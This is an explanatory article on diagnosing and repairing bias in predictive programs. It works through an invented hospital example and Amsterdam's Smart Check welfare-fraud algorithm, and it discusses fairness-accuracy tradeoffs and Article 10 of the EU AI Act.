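People were somewhat better at rejecting the unbalanced program's mistakes, but they also ignored most of its good advice. The researchers suggest that participants noticed its systematic errors and stopped trusting it. Some of that distrust was sensible, because the program kept diagnosing a very rare disease.

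Still, the unbalanced program's advice doubled the odds that participants would answer "dengue" rather than "cold", compared with the balanced program's advice. Over the 60 cases, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice on each case. The researchers added this analysis of change over time after registering their plans, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison in the table.

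The study was small, used artificial patients and showed people programs that were wrong half the time, an error rate that would make anyone wary. The researchers conclude that developers should balance their data. But a third of the patients in the balanced program's training data had dengue, which is also far from the situation in Europe, and the experiment included no program trained on the real mix of diseases. The experiment shows that a program can mislead its users by overstating a rare outcome, and rebalancing can itself cause that overstatement.

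## Matching the repair to the cause

Suresh and Guttag give an example of two colleagues who each try to fix a program by adding records of women. This works for one program but not for the other, which learned from biased ratings of job candidates. In the first version of their paper, the program that improves is a smile detector that had lacked pictures of women.

A little notation shows why more files could not help the hiring program. Write *x* for the facts in a file and *y* for the recorded rating. With enough files, a flexible program's guess for a given *x* approaches the average rating of people with those facts, written E[*y* | *x*]. Suppose that *q* is a candidate's true quality and that raters take *b* points off every woman. Then, for women:

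E[*y* | *x*] = E[*q* | *x*] − *b*

The number of files doesn't appear in this equation. Going from 100 women's files to 100,000 would make the program's erratic guesses steady, but they would still be *b* points too low on average. Collecting more cases wouldn't fix a wrong feature either, because it changes how often each *x* occurs, not what the recorded values mean.

A developer can shift E[*y* | *x*] by choosing cases according to their labels, for example by counting highly rated women twice. That could cancel the penalty, but only if the developer knows the size of *b*, which the files don't contain.

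### Five checks

Developers can look for the cause in a fixed order, starting with checks that need only the existing records.

| Check | Result that suggests a cause | Result that counts against it | Repair to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare error rates by group | A gap: the program reproduces one group's labels less well | No gap: poor fit is unlikely, but the labels may be wrong | Depends on the later checks |
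| 2. Plot error against the number of examples | Error is still falling: too few examples | Error has levelled off: a shortage is unlikely | More records; if the curve is flat, better features or worst-group training |
| 3. Compare the label with an independent measure | People with the same true outcome get different labels | The two agree equally well in each group | A different target |
| 4. List the cases with no outcome | Whole kinds of people are missing | Few are missing, from every group alike | Exploration, such as accepting some people at random |
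| 5. Vary the cutoff | The gap closes at another acceptable cutoff | The gap persists at every cutoff | A new cutoff, or separate cutoffs |

The first two checks rely on the label being correct, so they can't reveal a fault in it. The cutoff comes last because moving it can hide a gap that has another cause.

Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, also treat bias as evidence of a weakness in a system's design. Their much longer scheme links 30 types of bias to 16 ways of testing for them and 20 countermeasures. They warn that an overall improvement can reverse when the developer divides people into different groups.

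### An invented hospital

Suresh and Guttag mention that developers use prescriptions for pain medication as a stand-in for patients' pain. Suppose a hospital wants a nurse to visit everyone in severe pain after surgery. It trains a program on 8,000 patients from group A and 2,000 from group B. Each patient's label records whether a doctor prescribed strong pain relief. The hospital then tests the program on 1,000 more patients from each group.

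Doctors had prescribed strong relief to 360 of the test patients in A and 240 in B. In the first check, the program finds 288 of these patients in A and 180 in B, so it misses 20% in A and 25% in B, a gap of five percentage points.

For the second, the hospital retrains the program on fewer of B's records. The program misses 33% of B's labelled patients with 500 records, 28% with 1,000 and 25% with all 2,000. As records are added, the miss rate is heading for about 20%, the same as in A. A hospital that stopped testing here would buy more records from group B and expect to close the gap.

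Next the hospital asks the test patients to rate their own pain. In each group 400 report severe pain, including everyone who had a prescription. Doctors had therefore treated 90% of the patients in severe pain in A and only 60% in B. The program flags 300 of the 400 in A and 220 in B, so it misses 25% and 45%. It had flagged 60 patients in B who had no prescription, which looked like mistakes, but 40 of them reported severe pain.

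More records with the old label would help a little. If they cut B's misses from 25% to 20% of labelled patients, the program would find 12 more people but still miss about 42% of those in severe pain.

In the fourth check, the hospital finds 30 more patients in each group who left before anyone recorded their pain. Even if all of them were in severe pain and the program would have flagged every one in B and none in A, the gap would only shrink from 20 points to about 12, so missing outcomes can't explain all of it. Finally, the hospital lowers the cutoff until the program flags 1,000 of the 2,000 test patients instead of 600. The program now flags 350 patients with severe pain in A and 290 in B, which leaves a gap of 15 points.

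The main fault is the label, so the hospital should train on patients' own reports of pain. But it has reports from only 2,000 people, so it needs to collect more and then repeat the second check. It should also check whether the two groups use the pain scale the same way. If members of B give higher ratings for the same pain, part of the apparent undertreatment is an error in the new measure.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

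Amsterdam found how hard this is with real records. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a program to flag welfare applications for staff to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the program with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint account, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), explains that the city was cautious because Dutch authorities, using an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

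Investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank records from people applying for social assistance and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted fewer investigations with a higher success rate. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, because anyone who receives too much has to repay it.

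The program used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the program on 3,400 past investigations. It flagged applications scoring above 0.56 for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, adds that an employee would first check whether each flagged application warranted investigation.

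The training data had two evident weaknesses. More than half the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the ordinary welfare population. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The city judged fairness by the share of all people in a group whom the program wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version show that this choice mattered.

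| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. The percentages imply that about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". Because these base rates differ, no imperfect program could have made the two groups equal on all four measures.

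The city next ran the program on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The program was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

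### Reweighting the past

To remove the difference by nationality, the team tried reweighting the cases based on both nationality and label. Among cases labelled "investigation-worthy", this gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and among the other cases it did the opposite. Suppose 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases have the label "investigation-worthy". Reweighting would give each of those 40 Western cases more weight and each of those 60 non-Western cases less.

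| Group | Label | Cases | Weight of each | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western | Not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western | Worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western | Not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, both groups appear to have a base rate of 50%, so the program gains nothing from features that merely reveal nationality.

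The repair worked on the city's measure, since Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the program was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. According to the public register entry, it treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the gap in how often a flag was wrong had grown substantially. So had the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not examined.

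Some critics had objected to the project on other grounds. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients and advocates, wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing one characteristic would not protect people with a combination of characteristics. Suppose a program wrongly flags 20% of Dutch women, 10% of Dutch men, 10% of migrant women and 20% of migrant men, and the four groups are equally large. The rate is then 15% for women, men, Dutch people and migrants alike, so testing one characteristic at a time would not reveal the differences between the four groups.

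### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city piloted the reweighted program on nearly 1,600 incoming applications (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The program flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed. The program was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

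The project's staff wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a program with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

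### Why the correction did not hold

The surplus of flags is the easier failure to explain, because the program had learned from cases of which more than half were worth investigating. If the true share among new applicants was 7%, and the two populations were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that a case was worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

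Overcorrection could explain the reversal, whereas a higher cutoff would not have. A fixed correction works only while the bias it corrects stays the same size. Suppose the first version wrongly flagged 16% of non-Western and 8% of Western applicants in the old data, and the weights moved both figures to 12%. If the first version would have wrongly flagged 12% of each group among the new applicants, the same weights might lower the non-Western figure to 8% and raise the Western figure to 16%.

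Overcorrection is at best a partial explanation, though, because the gap between men and women also reversed, even though the weights did not account for sex. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones in other ways, or staff may have applied the loose definition of "investigation-worthy" differently.

Chance may also have contributed. In a hypothetical pilot with 800 men and 800 women, if the program wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That difference of 2.2 percentage points is only about 1.4 times the typical error from chance. If the program wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would be about twice the typical error, and so harder to dismiss as chance. A sample of 1,600 applications is also small for judging several groups at once.

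The city had also corrected a difference without establishing its cause. The weights removed a real difference from the training data if non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes on their forms, but a false one if earlier investigators had been too quick to label them. The third of the five checks could have separated these cases, but only with a measure that did not depend on the investigators' judgement. The fourth would have shown that the training records covered only people whom somebody had chosen to investigate.

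Amsterdam has since planned a trial of random checks that could help with the second problem. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the council drafted in 2024, says these would be added to the checks that staff make because of a suspicion. Since nobody would pick out the applications first, random checks would show how often each group's applications contain errors. They would still rely on staff to recognise errors consistently.

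Decisions remained biased after the city stopped the Smart Check pilot, because it went back to caseworkers whose own errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a decision to go back to the analog process", which he says has its own biases. He has a point, but Smart Check was worth its cost and risk only if it was better than the caseworkers, and the pilot gave no evidence that it was.

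### What a repair costs in accuracy

Recent comparisons of repair methods give little support for a standard remedy. Arif Khan and colleagues found in 2025 that no way of handling missing values was best overall, and Andersen and colleagues found in 2026 that rebalancing rare outcomes slightly worsened the ranking of patients. In the 2025 experiment that changed the mix of bird species, most methods lost accuracy in the worst group once its make-up changed, which makes it the closest laboratory parallel to Amsterdam. After the repair to Smart Check, parents, whom it did not target, ended up worse off relative to others.

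Whether fairness reduces accuracy depends partly on the definition of fairness. *Demographic parity* requires a program to flag the same share of every group. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, and the outcome occurs for 20 people in A and 40 in B. A perfect program flags exactly those 60 people. To flag equal numbers in both groups, it would have to make at least 20 mistakes among the 200 people, so its accuracy could not exceed 90%. *Equalized odds* requires equal error rates across groups. A perfect program makes no errors, so it meets this requirement without losing accuracy.

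Real programs are imperfect, and the tradeoff in closing a gap depends on its cause. Adding records from a scarce group may require no tradeoff, whereas worst-group training reduced overall accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' tests, and equal opportunity reduced the profit of Hardt and colleagues' hypothetical lender.

If the label is wrong, an apparent loss of accuracy may not be real. Suppose the invented hospital retrains its program on patients' reports, and the program now finds 300 of the 400 people in severe pain in each group. Its agreement with doctors' prescriptions in B might well fall, even though it would find 80 more patients who needed a nurse.

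Applying a fairness rule to the old label could also mislead the hospital. If the rule equalised the share of labelled patients whom the program misses, at 20% in both groups, the program would look fair by that measure but still miss far more of B's patients in severe pain. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that fairness measures are especially prone to this kind of failure. In their lending example, clerks give men more time to repay than women, so women appear to pay late more often. A rule that equalises errors against those records treats them as accurate, even though the clerks' leniency towards men has distorted them.

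Weerts and colleagues also point out that the same prediction can help one person and harm another. Everyone who gets a job interview may benefit, but a preventive treatment with severe side effects harms a patient who was never going to fall ill. Groups treated at equal rates can therefore benefit unequally. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts argues for addressing the deeper causes of discrimination instead of adding "some optimization on top". She suggests it might be better to prevent welfare fraud in the first place. De Zwart had asked why Amsterdam didn't instead build a program to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

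### Testing without the protected attribute

The first check requires knowing who belongs to which group. Amsterdam held data on nationality, sex, age and parenthood, so it could test for differences in those even though the program didn't use the first three as features. But according to its letter to the council, the welfare office doesn't ask about or record religion or origin, to keep such information from influencing decisions. This also prevents the office from checking directly whether its decisions disadvantage a religious minority.

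An organisation can guess the missing attribute from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did with credit records, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. For two equally large groups, if the guesses are right with the same probability *a* in each and the mistakes are unrelated to the program's errors:

measured gap = true gap × (2*a* − 1)

Suppose the program wrongly flags 10% of group A and 30% of group B. If 80% of the guesses about group membership are right, the test will show rates of 14% and 26%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. If only half the guesses are right, the test will show no gap.

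Outsiders may be unable to see the data even when the organisation holds it. European data protection law barred Amsterdam from giving reporters individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters sent their tests to the city, where officials ran them and returned only totals. This protected applicants' privacy and let the reporters discover the effect on parents. But the reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not reproduce every result when it reran some of its own analyses.

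Even a good statistical test may not settle a legal question. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch survey of statistical methods for measuring and preventing discrimination, finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how closely these methods match the legal test for discrimination.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act contains the bloc's main rules on this subject. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many programs used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also state what they assume the data measure, identify gaps, and look for and correct biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

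Representative data would have helped the engineer with the smile detector. For the hiring program, the duty to state what the data measure is more useful, because even perfectly representative ratings can be *b* points too low for every woman.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted in July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU product laws. A listed system already on the market before its date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

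Article 10 originally also let developers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, to detect and correct bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026), the amendment extends that permission to developers and users of other AI systems, but only where the processing is "strictly necessary". Under the safeguards Orrick lists, an organisation must first consider whether less sensitive or artificial data would do. It must also replace names with codes, restrict who can see and share the data, and delete them promptly.

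The amendment permits such testing but doesn't require it, and it doesn't provide data that nobody has collected. Amsterdam's welfare office would still have to ask at least a sample of applicants about their religion, and some might not want to tell an authority that can investigate them.
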